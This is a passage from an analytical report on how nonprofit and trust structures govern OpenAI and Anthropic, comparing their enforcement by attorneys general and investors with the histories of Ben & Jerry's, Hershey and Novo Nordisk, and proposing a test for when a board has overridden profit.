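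Ebrahim thinks the attorneys general failed the public. He compares OpenAI with Health Net, a Californian nonprofit. When Health Net became a for-profit insurer in 1992, regulators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a separate health foundation. The same share of OpenAI would have been worth about $400 billion. OpenAI had already promised investors a large part of its future profits, so the attorneys general probably could not have obtained 80%. They could still have insisted on a foundation with its own directors.

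Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, argues that leading AI companies end up putting money ahead of mission when the two conflict, whatever their legal structure. The negotiations over OpenAI are a partial exception. Two officials with a duty to the charity made the company keep nonprofit control, but investors still got shares with no cap on returns.

### The 20 concessions

Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the restructuring agreements and assessed each in September 2026. In the table, "presumed met" means the watchdogs saw no sign of a breach.

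| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Watchdogs' assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Control (2 terms) | The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors and must approve major changes, such as a sale of the company | 1 met, 1 presumed met |
| Purpose (3) | Both bodies share one mission; OpenAI Group publishes the OpenAI Charter; the Foundation's directors serve the mission and the public | 2 met, 1 presumed met |
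| Safety (5) | The mission-only duty; the SSC's approval right; its power to halt releases; a chair from outside the company's board; continued work to protect teenagers | 1 met, 2 presumed met, 1 partly met, 1 possibly breached |
| Directors (4) | A second nonprofit-only director; an independent majority at OpenAI Group; conflict rules and independent committees; annual training | 1 presumed met, 1 uncertain, 1 possibly breached, 1 not yet due |
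| Assets and location (3) | Headquarters in California; proper use of charitable assets; free staff and resources for the Foundation | 1 met, 1 presumed met, 1 possibly breached |
| Reporting (3) | Annual public reports on the mission; regular meetings with the attorneys general; notice of major changes | 2 presumed met, 1 not yet due |

The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles, promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A lawyer in Delaware's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. However, Not For Private Gain points out that the promise does not legally bind OpenAI Group because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

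California's terms form a signed agreement, while Delaware's are conditions attached to a formal statement that Jennings did not object. Specific terms are much easier to enforce than a fiduciary duty. If the Foundation had failed to appoint a second nonprofit-only director by the deadline, Bonta could have proved it by comparing two lists of names. OpenAI also accepted the San Francisco Superior Court's jurisdiction over disputes about the agreement, which makes its earlier arguments about California's authority less useful.

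California's agreement is with the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, so if OpenAI Group broke a term, Attorney General Bonta would probably have to sue the Foundation. The Foundation's board, which overlaps with the company's, would then have to make the company comply.

### Notice, remedies and expiry

The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, a material cut in the rights of the Class N stock or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not begin if the notice omits a material fact. The California Attorney General's memorandum provides no veto, so an attorney general who objects has those 21 days to persuade the Foundation not to consent or to ask a judge to block the proposal.

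The memorandum sets no fines either. A judge could order OpenAI to do what it promised, which would be a good remedy for a missing report or an empty board seat but a poor one for a dangerous model that millions of people were already using. Bonta also relied on OpenAI having given him complete and accurate information, so a serious omission could in theory reopen the whole restructuring. In practice, a judge would hesitate to undo it after investors had put in so much money. SoftBank alone completed a $41 billion investment two months after the agreement.

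California's agreement has no expiry date, and either side can end it only with the other's written consent. But its main terms on control lapse if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock, and the memorandum leaves that decision to the Foundation's board, where six dual directors would be enough for a majority. They would almost certainly have to give notice first, and would have to argue that giving up control served the mission. It would have been more cautious to require a judge's approval as well.

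### Compliance after a year

Not For Private Gain rated five terms as met and eight as presumed met. For several of those eight, outsiders can't check whether the term was met. For example, nothing about OpenAI's meetings with the attorneys general is public. The attorneys general should know more than the watchdogs. California is entitled to see the contract behind the SSC's approval right, and it can meet OpenAI's executives every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year.

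OpenAI has since met one of the two terms that were not yet due by appointing Christiano. The other, an annual report on its mission, had not appeared when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and there was still no sign of it in early December. The restructuring closed on October 28, 2025, so a natural reading would make the first report due a year later. But the memorandum requires reports only "at least annually" and sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue that it is not late. The watchdogs wanted the report to explain, among other things, how OpenAI would carry out its promise to stop competing and whether the SSC's rights would survive a share offering.

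Their suspicion that OpenAI broke the mission-only duty rests largely on the Hugging Face incident, and I find this their weakest charge. Careless testing can lead to a break-in even if no director thinks about money. To prove a breach, an attorney general would need to show that the directors took part in the decisions and let stockholders' interests influence them.

The complaint about resources has better evidence, since the watchdogs could find nobody at the Foundation who worked on overseeing the company. But OpenAI Group only has to supply what the Foundation reasonably needs, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If that board never asked for staff, the company kept its promise, but the directors may have neglected their duty.

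Other terms are so loose that OpenAI could hardly break them. OpenAI Group's own board judges whether its members are independent. The term on teenagers requires OpenAI to continue taking measures to reduce risks. It has done so, though Florida's attorney general and others are suing over whether the measures are adequate. California can most easily enforce the terms on headquarters, board seats and notice, which cost OpenAI little. The terms that might prevent a profitable release depend on what OpenAI's own boards consider reasonable.

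OpenAI presents the first year more favourably. Taylor describes the Foundation's control as keeping the mission "at the center", and OpenAI points to the Foundation's plans for disease research, jobs, community programmes and society's resilience to AI. Not For Private Gain agrees that these areas fit the mission and praises several of the people hired to run them, but is less happy with the pace. The $1 billion planned for the year from March 2026 is about 0.6% of the $167 billion in the tax filing that Slashdot describes. A private foundation generally has to pay out 5% a year, which would be more than $8 billion. The OpenAI Foundation is not legally a private foundation, and none of the 20 terms sets a minimum for its giving.

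### Investigations under other laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The report, published that October, mentioned no findings. The investigation could establish when OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee first heard about the problem. If its members knew in time to act and did nothing, Bonta would have a much stronger case for neglect than the break-in alone provides.

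California can also use SB 53, its safety law for developers of the most advanced models, to penalize a company that ignores its own published safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, believes OpenAI may have broken this law when it released Astra. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group found that OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to, including one on the danger of losing control of a model. But the law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which a model earning $5.2 billion a year makes in less than two hours.

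On October 14 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents about safety incidents from both OpenAI and Anthropic. The House Oversight Committee is also investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look closely at Altman's business dealings before OpenAI sells shares. Consumer and securities laws apply to companies of any structure, including Meta and xAI, so officials enforcing them have no reason to ask whether a nonprofit's board did its job.

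### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and was an early donor. His central claim was breach of charitable trust. He argued that he had given money to a charity and that Altman and others had turned it into a business for private gain. An ordinary donor could not have brought such a claim, so he had to show that his gifts came with terms he could enforce. Some of his arguments overlapped with those of the groups that had petitioned Bonta, and OpenAI had told Bonta that many of these "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

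A federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports the ruling but not the jury's grounds. A donor can lose such a case because no enforceable trust existed, because the charity kept to its terms, or because he sued too late. The ruling would be evidence of OpenAI's loyalty to its mission only if the jury found that OpenAI had kept to the terms.

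Whatever happens on any appeal, Musk's case was about promises to a donor in OpenAI's early years. It did not decide whether the Foundation's directors are now fulfilling their duty to the mission, or whether OpenAI has complied with the 2025 agreements. Musk's defeat should not prevent an attorney general from suing on behalf of the public, and California's memorandum reserves the state's rights in other litigation.

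The trial still gave outsiders useful information. Kolter testified about the SSC's two formal delays, and the evidence revealed directors' stakes in OpenAI's suppliers. An attorney general can now use that material without having to get it from the company.

### Anthropic has no charity regulator

Anthropic has never been a charity, so no attorney general is responsible for protecting its mission. It is up to the company and its larger long-term stockholders to enforce the Trust agreement. Morley and colleagues also describe a separate administrative trustee, whose narrow role is to ensure that disputes fall under Delaware law and courts. Stockholders can also sue over the PBC balance, but they face the difficulties already described.

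The trust agreement gives the power to enforce it mainly to people who have more reason to sue cautious trustees than lenient ones. If the trustees stop reading their safety briefings and keep electing directors who approve every release, the company sells its models sooner, the stockholders profit, and the people at risk have no right to sue. But if the trustees choose directors who block a lucrative model, both the company and its investors have a motive to take them to court.

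A new trust could name an enforcer with no financial stake, perhaps a retired judge or a university. The enforcer would need the right to see the trustees' records and an annual budget that the company could not cut. This would not require a new regulator, since a trust agreement can give more than one party the right to sue.

Since Anthropic's listing in November, securities law has required it to publish regular reports and disclose promptly when a director leaves or its charter changes, so outsiders should no longer have to guess how the board's membership has changed. People who bought shares in the offering can also sue if the prospectus misled them about something important. Anthropic told them that it intends the Trust to operate as "an independent body of financially disinterested trustees". If the company had concealed payments to a trustee, and the shares fell from $83 to $70 when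 the payments became public, buyers might recover up to $13 a share.

Securities law gives Anthropic a strong reason to describe the Trust accurately, but it doesn't give the trustees any additional reason to be careful, because it compensates investors for money they lost through false statements. If the trustees accepted a weaker safety rule and the share price rose, no investor would have a loss to sue over. A company can also protect itself by disclosing that its governance might not work.

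### Staff and political freedom

Critics of relying on attorneys general can point out that their offices have many other duties and few AI experts. Bonta and Jennings are also elected officials, who may not want to fight a large employer. California's memorandum partly supports this worry. Its opening credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy, and its first term keeps both headquarters in California. Bonta had to protect a charity meant to benefit all of humanity while also negotiating for his state, and OpenAI could offer the state economic benefits unrelated to safety.

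Politics can also make an attorney general too aggressive. Pennsylvania's attorney general was running for governor in 2002 when he went to court to stop the sale of Hershey.

The shortage of staff is easier to fix. Jennings hired outside lawyers and bankers for the restructuring, and California can charge the Foundation for experts who review a deal covered by the 21-day notice, but not for everyday supervision. If Bonta wants engineers to examine whether the SSC should have stopped a test, the state has to pay them. A future agreement could require the nonprofit to fund $5 million of independent monitoring a year, or about 0.003% of assets in the OpenAI Foundation's case.

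Having two attorneys general also helps, because either can act if the other is reluctant. Jennings has said "we are not shy to go into the courtroom", and OpenAI took both offices seriously enough to abandon its original plan. The critics are probably right about routine supervision, where officials see little and have no deadline to exploit, but they underestimate officials' power when a company urgently needs them not to object.

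### New terms before a share offering

OpenAI may soon ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. Jesse Fried, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the paper on Ben & Jerry's risk, told Gioino in June 2026 that he would not be surprised if it did so, should its structure prevent it from selling shares to the public at a reasonable valuation. He added that Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants".

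Anthropic's offering has since weakened the premise that investors insist on a conventional board. They bought about $93.5 billion of its shares even though the Trust elects most of the directors. OpenAI's bankers could still argue that OpenAI's shares would be harder to sell, because the Foundation appoints every director and investors cannot vote to end its power.

If OpenAI does ask, the attorneys general will have the same kind of bargaining power as in 2025, because the date of the offering will put pressure on OpenAI as the debt deadline did then. In return for any change, they could demand separate lawyers for the Foundation, publication of the SSC's contract and more nonprofit-only directors. They could also give way, and the memorandum does not require them to consult the public or a judge before they agree to end it. A new attorney general with different priorities could therefore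 release OpenAI from its promises by signing a letter. An agreement meant to last for decades should require at least 60 days' public notice and a court's approval before anyone weakens it.

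## Learning from Ben & Jerry's, Hershey and Novo Nordisk

The arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic are too new to show how they will work under later directors. Three other companies have longer histories. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it gave authority over the company's social mission to a board most of whose members it could not elect. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Only the Ben & Jerry's board had a mission that could seriously conflict with the owner's profit, and all its independent directors have since lost or given up their seats.

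### The Ben & Jerry's board under Unilever

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to promote social causes as well as to make money. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak. Unilever paid $326 million for the company, according to Legal Newsline, and agreed in the deal to protect its social mission.

Fried and Reiter describe the structure of the Ben & Jerry's board, drawing on the company's governing documents. The board had 11 seats. Unilever filled two, one with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who elected one another by majority vote, and only a majority of them could have a colleague removed.

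The board was primarily responsible for preserving the social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from using or licensing the trademark in a way that a majority of directors reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. It also decided where the company's charitable contributions went, including those to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity.

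Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance and operations. It appointed the chief executive after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive managed all the staff, even those who ran the company's website. Ben & Jerry's describes the board in *How We're Structured* as "not a governing body in the conventional sense". The directors could tell the chief executive that a plan would harm the mission, but they could not choose a chief executive who agreed with them.

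The board may have won one dispute that cost Unilever money. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing the factory in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors decided that this would devastate the local economy and violate the social mission, and Unilever agreed to keep the factory open. If closing it would have saved money and Unilever gave way only because of the board, then the board overrode Unilever's financial interest. But this account comes from the board's 2022 lawsuit against Unilever, and Ben & Jerry's also had commercial reasons to keep the factory because it uses its Vermont origins to sell ice cream.

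For the next 13 years the two sides settled their disagreements in private, although the directors sometimes considered suing.

### The West Bank decision

The Israeli businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the territories it has occupied since 1967. In July 2020 the board told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, because selling in the occupied territories was inconsistent with its values.

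The directors did not even control the wording of the announcement. The chief executive went against their wishes and added a promise that Ben & Jerry's would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The promise undermined the decision, because Israeli law prevented a company from selling in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements. The directors could only send NBC News their own statement.

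At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of its stock. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him everything he needed to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names for as long as he liked. His licence still had six months left, so sales never stopped, and the board's decision, which Unilever had opposed, never took effect.

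The directors sued in July 2022 and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million to human rights groups chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It later promised $2 million a year to buy Palestinian almonds or support the farmers who grow them. The directors obtained money for a related cause but did not get the trademarks back. Unilever then rejected the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the board sued again, alleging that Unilever had broken the settlement and blocked the board's public statements about Israel. Unilever denied the claims.

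The directors also depended on Unilever for their pay. In *Refutation of Allegations Against A Mittal and Foundation* (2026), published by the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, the independent directors accuse Unilever of freezing their compensation during the dispute over Israel. This is one side's account. A contract requiring Unilever to pay the directors' fees several years in advance could have removed the temptation to withhold them.

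### How the owner replaced the directors

Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. It kept a 19.9% stake, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*. During the separation, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years' service, including years already served, which made Mittal and two other directors ineligible. The remaining three Class I directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. By January 2026, six of the board's eight members had left and the other two had links to the owner, Bloomberg Law reported in *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

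Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Jochanan Senf, told The Shelby Report (2025) that the changes would strengthen governance and make the board more accountable. Term limits are a normal way to refresh a board whose members choose one another. But an owner who introduces them during a lawsuit, and counts past service, can pick a limit that removes the people suing it.

On August 21, 2026, Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, dismissed seven of the ten claims in the 2024 lawsuit and part of an eighth. He held that neither the Class I directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. He reasoned that the merger agreement outlined the board's powers "exhaustively" and did not include that right (Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to an injunction if Unilever broke it, but if the directors cannot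 sue in the company's name, managers appointed by the owner decide whether to enforce it.

Castel did let the directors challenge the new eligibility rules, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), so a court may still find that Magnum had no right to impose them. The claims over missed payments also survived.

Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors, including a civil rights lawyer and the head of a group that campaigns for economic equality. The company found them through a recruitment agency, according to ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry’s appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance*. Cohen said the company had added them improperly, but its spokesperson said the merger agreement called for such appointments, according to *Ben & Jerry’s legacy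 hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026). The new directors may still resist the company, but knowing what happened to their predecessors could discourage them.

The Ben & Jerry's Foundation received about $5 million a year from the company until June 2025, when Unilever stopped the payments, saying the trustees had resisted an audit. The foundation now says it will close by the end of 2026 because of the cuts, an account Magnum calls a "mischaracterization" (Brady, 2026, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*). Ben & Jerry's sales grew 9% over the first nine months of the year, so customers have not punished Magnum for the dispute.

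A similar arrangement could avoid several of these weaknesses. The directors controlled elections to their seats, but the owner changed who was eligible, so changes to eligibility should need the directors' consent. The trademark veto applied to actions by the chief executive, and a better one would also prevent the owner from transferring the trademark. Directors also need an explicit right to sue in the company's name, with money set aside for lawyers.

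### Why Fried and Reiter think such boards can do too much

Fried and Reiter use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who choose their own successors and can override investors for the sake of a mission. They count three companies that have both investors and such guardians: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

Their argument starts from the premise that guardians answer to nobody. Investors normally cannot replace guardians, whose legal duties allow them to put other goals ahead of profit. The next premise is that a company cannot give guardians a useful incentive to pursue the mission. It can pay an ordinary director in shares, because the share price roughly measures what investors want, but nothing comparable measures a benefit to humanity.

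Guardians with neither accountability nor incentives may do too little, because investors, business partners and employees with shares press them to favour profit and they gain nothing by resisting. Most critics of these boards raise only this problem. Fried and Reiter add that the same guardians may do too much, because nothing restrains a board that becomes absorbed in a cause or misjudges its own strength. Such a board may harm investors and set back its own mission, an outcome they call "double trouble".

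Fried and Reiter cite two cases as evidence. The Ben & Jerry's directors cost Unilever a great deal and left Zinger with permanent rights instead of a licence that was about to expire. OpenAI's directors endangered the company in 2023 and then lost their seats to people less concerned with safety. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose such an arrangement again without something like Anthropic's failsafe vote. Gioino notes that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati each founded an AI company after leaving OpenAI, and neither gave their company guardians.

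Fried and Reiter do not expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat the events of 2023, but they worry about future directors, since nobody in 2000 would have predicted that the Ben & Jerry's board would fight its owner over the West Bank. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because less careful rivals would take up whatever profitable projects those companies abandoned.

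### Testing the argument on three companies

Three companies are too few to estimate how often guardians fail. Anthropic's guardians had faced no comparable crisis when the paper appeared in May 2026, so two of the three had failed. Even if the three were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate would run from about 9% to 99%. A count of failures also leaves out how long each arrangement lasted. The Ben & Jerry's board went 21 years without a public breakdown, longer than OpenAI has existed.

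The result also depends heavily on which companies Fried and Reiter include. They leave out Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia because those companies have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk because their controlling bodies want much the same things as investors. That selection is reasonable for studying severe conflict, but it will contain more dramatic failures than the whole range of companies with self-perpetuating boards. It is also not obvious that Ben & Jerry's belongs in the group, since most of its stated priorities concerned farming, ingredients and charity, and Unilever tolerated them for two decades.

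Another possible diagnosis is that the Ben & Jerry's board had too little power. The directors could not choose the chief executive, control the website, keep the trademarks or, as it turned out, keep their seats, although Fried told Gioino that "basically these people could do whatever they wanted". Unilever defeated them with powers that the merger agreement had left it or that it was prepared to defend in court. A board that also controlled the business might have enforced the decision, although that could have cost investors more. Fried and Reiter partly allow for this in a footnote, suggesting that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

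They also argue that the decision on Israel lay outside the board's mission, which had focused on matters such as sustainability and was supposed to be nonpartisan. However, the directors had some support in the company's articles, which commit it to eliminating injustices in "local, national and international communities". A phrase that broad allows a board that once campaigned for family farms to take sides in a war under later directors. Founders who want to prevent this should list the decisions the mission covers.

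The cost to Unilever is uncertain too. Its market value fell by almost $10 billion, from about $150 billion, shortly after the announcement. But Unilever had published disappointing results at about the same time, as Fried and Reiter acknowledge, so nobody can say how much of the loss came from the ice cream dispute. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but investors had other complaints about him, including his failed attempt to buy a consumer health business from the drug company GSK.

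Fried was also an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the disputes the paper covers. He discloses this on the first page but doesn't say which dispute it was or which side called him. Readers can check the paper's argument against court filings and the companies' charters, so the disclosure is no reason to reject it. But they have reason to be careful with the paper's harsher descriptions of the directors, several of which come from Unilever's own filings.

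The paper is most convincing as a warning that a board can start a conflict it cannot win. The Ben & Jerry's directors announced a decision that the owner had the motive and the means to reverse, and OpenAI's directors did much the same two years later. Before it overrides a profitable choice, a board should work out how the owner, staff and suppliers could respond. But the paper does not establish that guardians usually harm their missions, or that a board would make wiser decisions without its protection.

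### Hershey

Milton Hershey gave most of his fortune to a trust for a school that he and his wife had founded for children in need. The trust now has about 80% of the votes at The Hershey Company and can choose all its directors. The trustees select their own successors, like the directors of the OpenAI Foundation, but their duty is to the school and its pupils. Hershey's profits pay for the school, so a trustee who wants to help the children also wants the company to earn more.

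In July 2002 the trustees tried to sell the trust's controlling stake in Hershey because most of the trust's wealth was in that one company and they wanted to diversify. People in the town of Hershey, Pennsylvania, feared that a buyer would close factories. The state's attorney general, Mike Fisher, opposed the sale because it might harm the community. He obtained a preliminary injunction in September, and the trustees soon abandoned the sale, turning down a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum company Wrigley.

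Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff measured what this cost in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). Their event study compared the shares' actual return around each announcement with the return predicted from the wider market's movements. The difference, called the abnormal return, is an estimate of what the news was worth to investors. Hershey's shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30 on news of the possible sale, an abnormal return of more than 25%. They fell to $65 after the trustees abandoned it, an abnormal return of nearly −12%.

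Klick and Sitkoff concluded that blocking the sale destroyed about $2.7 billion of shareholder wealth. The trust held a little under a third of the stock, so about $850 million of that loss fell on the school. In their view, the trust's control made Hershey less valuable to investors.

The method measures only shareholders' gains and losses. If a buyer would have paid more because it planned to close a factory in the town, part of the premium would have come from workers' wages, and society would have gained less than $2.7 billion. The study is still good evidence that keeping control was expensive.

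In 2002, Hershey's trustees tried to sell the company because they believed the sale would help the school. A public official stopped them in order to protect the town, so the trust did forgo a large sum, but its trustees did not choose to do so for their mission. The trust has controlled Hershey for more than a century partly because outsiders would not let it sell.

### Novo Nordisk

The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of Novo Nordisk's capital but 77% of its votes, through a class of shares with extra voting rights. Its statutes require it to provide a stable basis for the company's business and research. They also direct it to support medical research, hospital work on diabetes in Denmark, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. According to Fried and Reiter, the foundation provides that stability simply by keeping control, because no hostile bidder can buy the company.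 Its other work requires money from Novo Nordisk for many years.

The foundation showed in 2025 how quickly such an owner can act. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the market for obesity drugs, and its share price had fallen by more than half from its 2024 peak. The foundation wanted to replace much of the board at once, while the board's chair, Helge Lund, and his colleagues preferred to add a few new members and keep some continuity. In October the company announced that Lund and the other six independent directors would leave. Shareholders met on November 14 to elect replacements, and Lars Rebien Sørensen, who chaired the foundation and had once run the company, also became chair of Novo Nordisk.

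These events show that a foundation with no ordinary owners can still use its votes to control a company. The foundation replaced most of the directors elected by shareholders within a month, without the staff revolt that defeated OpenAI's nonprofit. But it acted because the company was performing badly, and ordinary investors with 77% of the votes might have done the same. The foundation has not yet shown that it would replace a board for pursuing too much profit.

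### Research on foundation-owned companies

Foundations control many large companies in northern Europe, including the brewer Carlsberg, so researchers can study far more than three cases. Earlier studies had found that foundation-owned companies were on average about as profitable as those with ordinary investors, which surprised many economists. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*, by Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen (2021), compared a little over 100 foundation-owned companies in Denmark to find out why some did better than others. Companies tended to perform better when there was more "managerial distance" between the foundation and the business, for example when different people sat on the two boards.

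This finding is relevant to OpenAI, where nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, and to Novo Nordisk, where one person came to chair both the foundation and the company. OpenAI says its overlap helps both commercial success and the mission, but the Danish evidence suggests otherwise. That evidence is only a correlation, and well-run foundations may simply be more likely to separate their boards.

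Thomsen and other colleagues also compared foundation-owned companies with other Danish companies in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). The foundation-owned companies survived longer, borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. They may have survived longer partly because founders usually give foundations businesses that are already successful, and a successful business is more likely to last under any owner.

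In *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg draw a distinction that helps explain how far these results apply to AI companies. A nonprofit may control a business to earn income for its charitable work, or to make sure that the business itself serves a social purpose. They place Novo Nordisk in the income-earning group and conclude that it maximises its cash flows much as its competitors do. Fried and Reiter use the same distinction, placing Hershey in the income-earning group and OpenAI in the social-purpose group.

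Good results on survival and profit therefore show that a company can prosper for decades under a board that investors cannot remove, which should reassure investors who fear that nonprofit control always ruins a business. They don't show that the controlling body will sometimes accept lower profits, which is the evidence that people worried about AI safety need.

### Foundations that live on dividends

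Suppose cutting the price of a drug would let more patients afford it but reduce Novo Nordisk's profit by $1 billion. The foundation owns 28% of the capital, so it would eventually lose up to $280 million that it could have spent on research and hospitals. To support the cut, its trustees would have to believe that cheaper drugs did more good than those grants. They might well believe that, but their charitable work would give them a reason to keep the price high. Hershey's trustees would face the same choice over a proposal to pay cocoa farmers more, because the school would bear part of the cost.

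The table compares how much each controlling body depends on the company's profits.

| | Its purpose | Its power over the company | Its share of the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's board, 2000–2025 | The company's historical social mission | Social mission and brand only | None, though it directed company donations |
| Hershey Trust | A school for children in need | About 80% of the votes | Large; dividends pay for the school |
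| Novo Nordisk Foundation | A stable company, plus medical research and other causes | 77% of the votes | About 28% |
| OpenAI Foundation | AGI that benefits all of humanity | Appoints every director | 26% of the stock at the restructuring |
| Anthropic's Trust | Combining profit with the long-term benefit of humanity | Elects four of seven directors | None |

The OpenAI Foundation's purpose, like that of the Ben & Jerry's board, can require the company to give up profitable business. But its finances resemble those of the Hershey Trust and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, because it pays for its grants out of a large stake in the company it oversees.

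Anthropic's trustees have no dividends to protect, so we can learn little from Hershey and Novo Nordisk about how the trustees will behave. They are closer to the old Ben & Jerry's directors, who could also oppose the owner without losing their own money. That freedom made the directors willing to act in 2021, but they failed because Unilever still held the trademarks and chose the chief executive.

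## Judging whether a board has overridden profit

The Ben & Jerry's directors defied their owner in public, so anyone could see that they had tried to override it and failed. AI companies make most of their safety decisions in private. When one announces that it has held back a model, its directors may have forced the delay on unwilling executives, or the executives may have chosen to wait and told the directors later. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill explains that outsiders find it hard to judge how well such companies are governed because the companies are "not required to make very much public".

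### A test with six conditions

An outsider can reasonably conclude that a board has overridden profit if six conditions hold:

1. The company would otherwise have gone ahead.
2. Holding back cost it real money, after counting any sales it made later anyway.
3. The board made the decision, not management.
4. The decision bound the executives, and they carried it out.
5. The directors who made it kept their seats, and the rules that gave them the power stayed in place.
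6. Somebody outside the company can check all of this.

Suppose a chief executive tells the board on Monday that a model will launch on Friday and bring in $400 million by the end of the quarter. The directors vote five to two to delay the launch by three months for more tests. The model launches three months later, all seven directors still have their seats a year after that, and an outside auditor has seen the launch plan, the forecast and the minutes. This board has overridden profit. But if the chief executive had told the head of testing the week before the meeting that the model wasn't ready, the board would not have overridden anyone, even though the minutes would be the same.

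It can take years to tell whether a board meets the survival condition. OpenAI's directors lost their seats within days of dismissing Sam Altman, but the Ben & Jerry's directors kept theirs for more than four years after the West Bank decision and would have met the condition if judged after one year.

### From charter text to audited records

The text of a charter or trust agreement is the weakest evidence, because it establishes only what a board is allowed to do. Readers can also disagree about what the text covers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (October 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reported that Anthropic's Trust could block important decisions under terms the company had not disclosed. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later. But in November the law professor Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he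 had seen "any explicit mandate" for the board to have the last word on releasing a dangerous model. The article and Frazier may both be right, since a power to block a merger does not necessarily cover a product launch.

A company's announcements are somewhat better evidence, because they describe something that happened, but the company chooses which decisions to announce and whom to credit. Press reports based on unnamed insiders can correct for this, although the insiders may have their own motives.

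Sworn testimony is stronger evidence still, because a witness who lies risks prosecution and the other side's lawyers can ask follow-up questions. But witnesses answer only the questions lawyers ask, and lawyers choose questions that might help win the case. Zico Kolter's testimony about the SSC's two delays establishes that the committee acted, but not what its action cost.

Documents from the time of the decision are better evidence than people's memories. Board minutes may lack detail, because company lawyers often draft them with future lawsuits in mind and may record only that the directors "discussed" a release. The papers that executives sent to the board beforehand are usually more revealing. For example, a memo that recommends a launch on June 1 and forecasts the revenue is evidence of both what executives proposed and how much money they expected it to bring in. The best evidence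 is an independent auditor's comparison of that memo with the minutes, the actual launch date and the accounts.

Outsiders rarely see such documents unless somebody sues. The account of the Waterbury factory comes from a lawsuit the Ben & Jerry's board filed, and the SSC's delays came to light because Elon Musk sued OpenAI. Evidence from lawsuits arrives late and mostly covers the questions the parties were disputing.

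### Five decisions compared

The table applies the test to the decisions that come closest to an override. It includes two Ben & Jerry's decisions because the company's board seems to have won one dispute and clearly lost the other.

| | SSC's two delays | Limited release of Mythos | Altman's dismissal, 2023 | Ben & Jerry's factory, 2008 | Ben & Jerry's in the West Bank, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
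| Would the company otherwise have gone ahead? | Probably, since the committee made formal requests | Unknown | Yes, Altman would have stayed | Yes, by the board's account | Yes, Unilever wanted to keep selling |
| Did it cost real money? | Unknown | Probably some sales | It endangered the whole company, but the board gave up no particular sale | Unknown | Yes, though nobody can say how much |
| Did the board decide? | Yes | The Trust reportedly had a part | Yes | Yes, by its own account | Yes |
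| Did executives carry it out? | Apparently | Yes, but they may have wanted it | Yes, for four days | Yes, the factory stayed open | No, sales never stopped |
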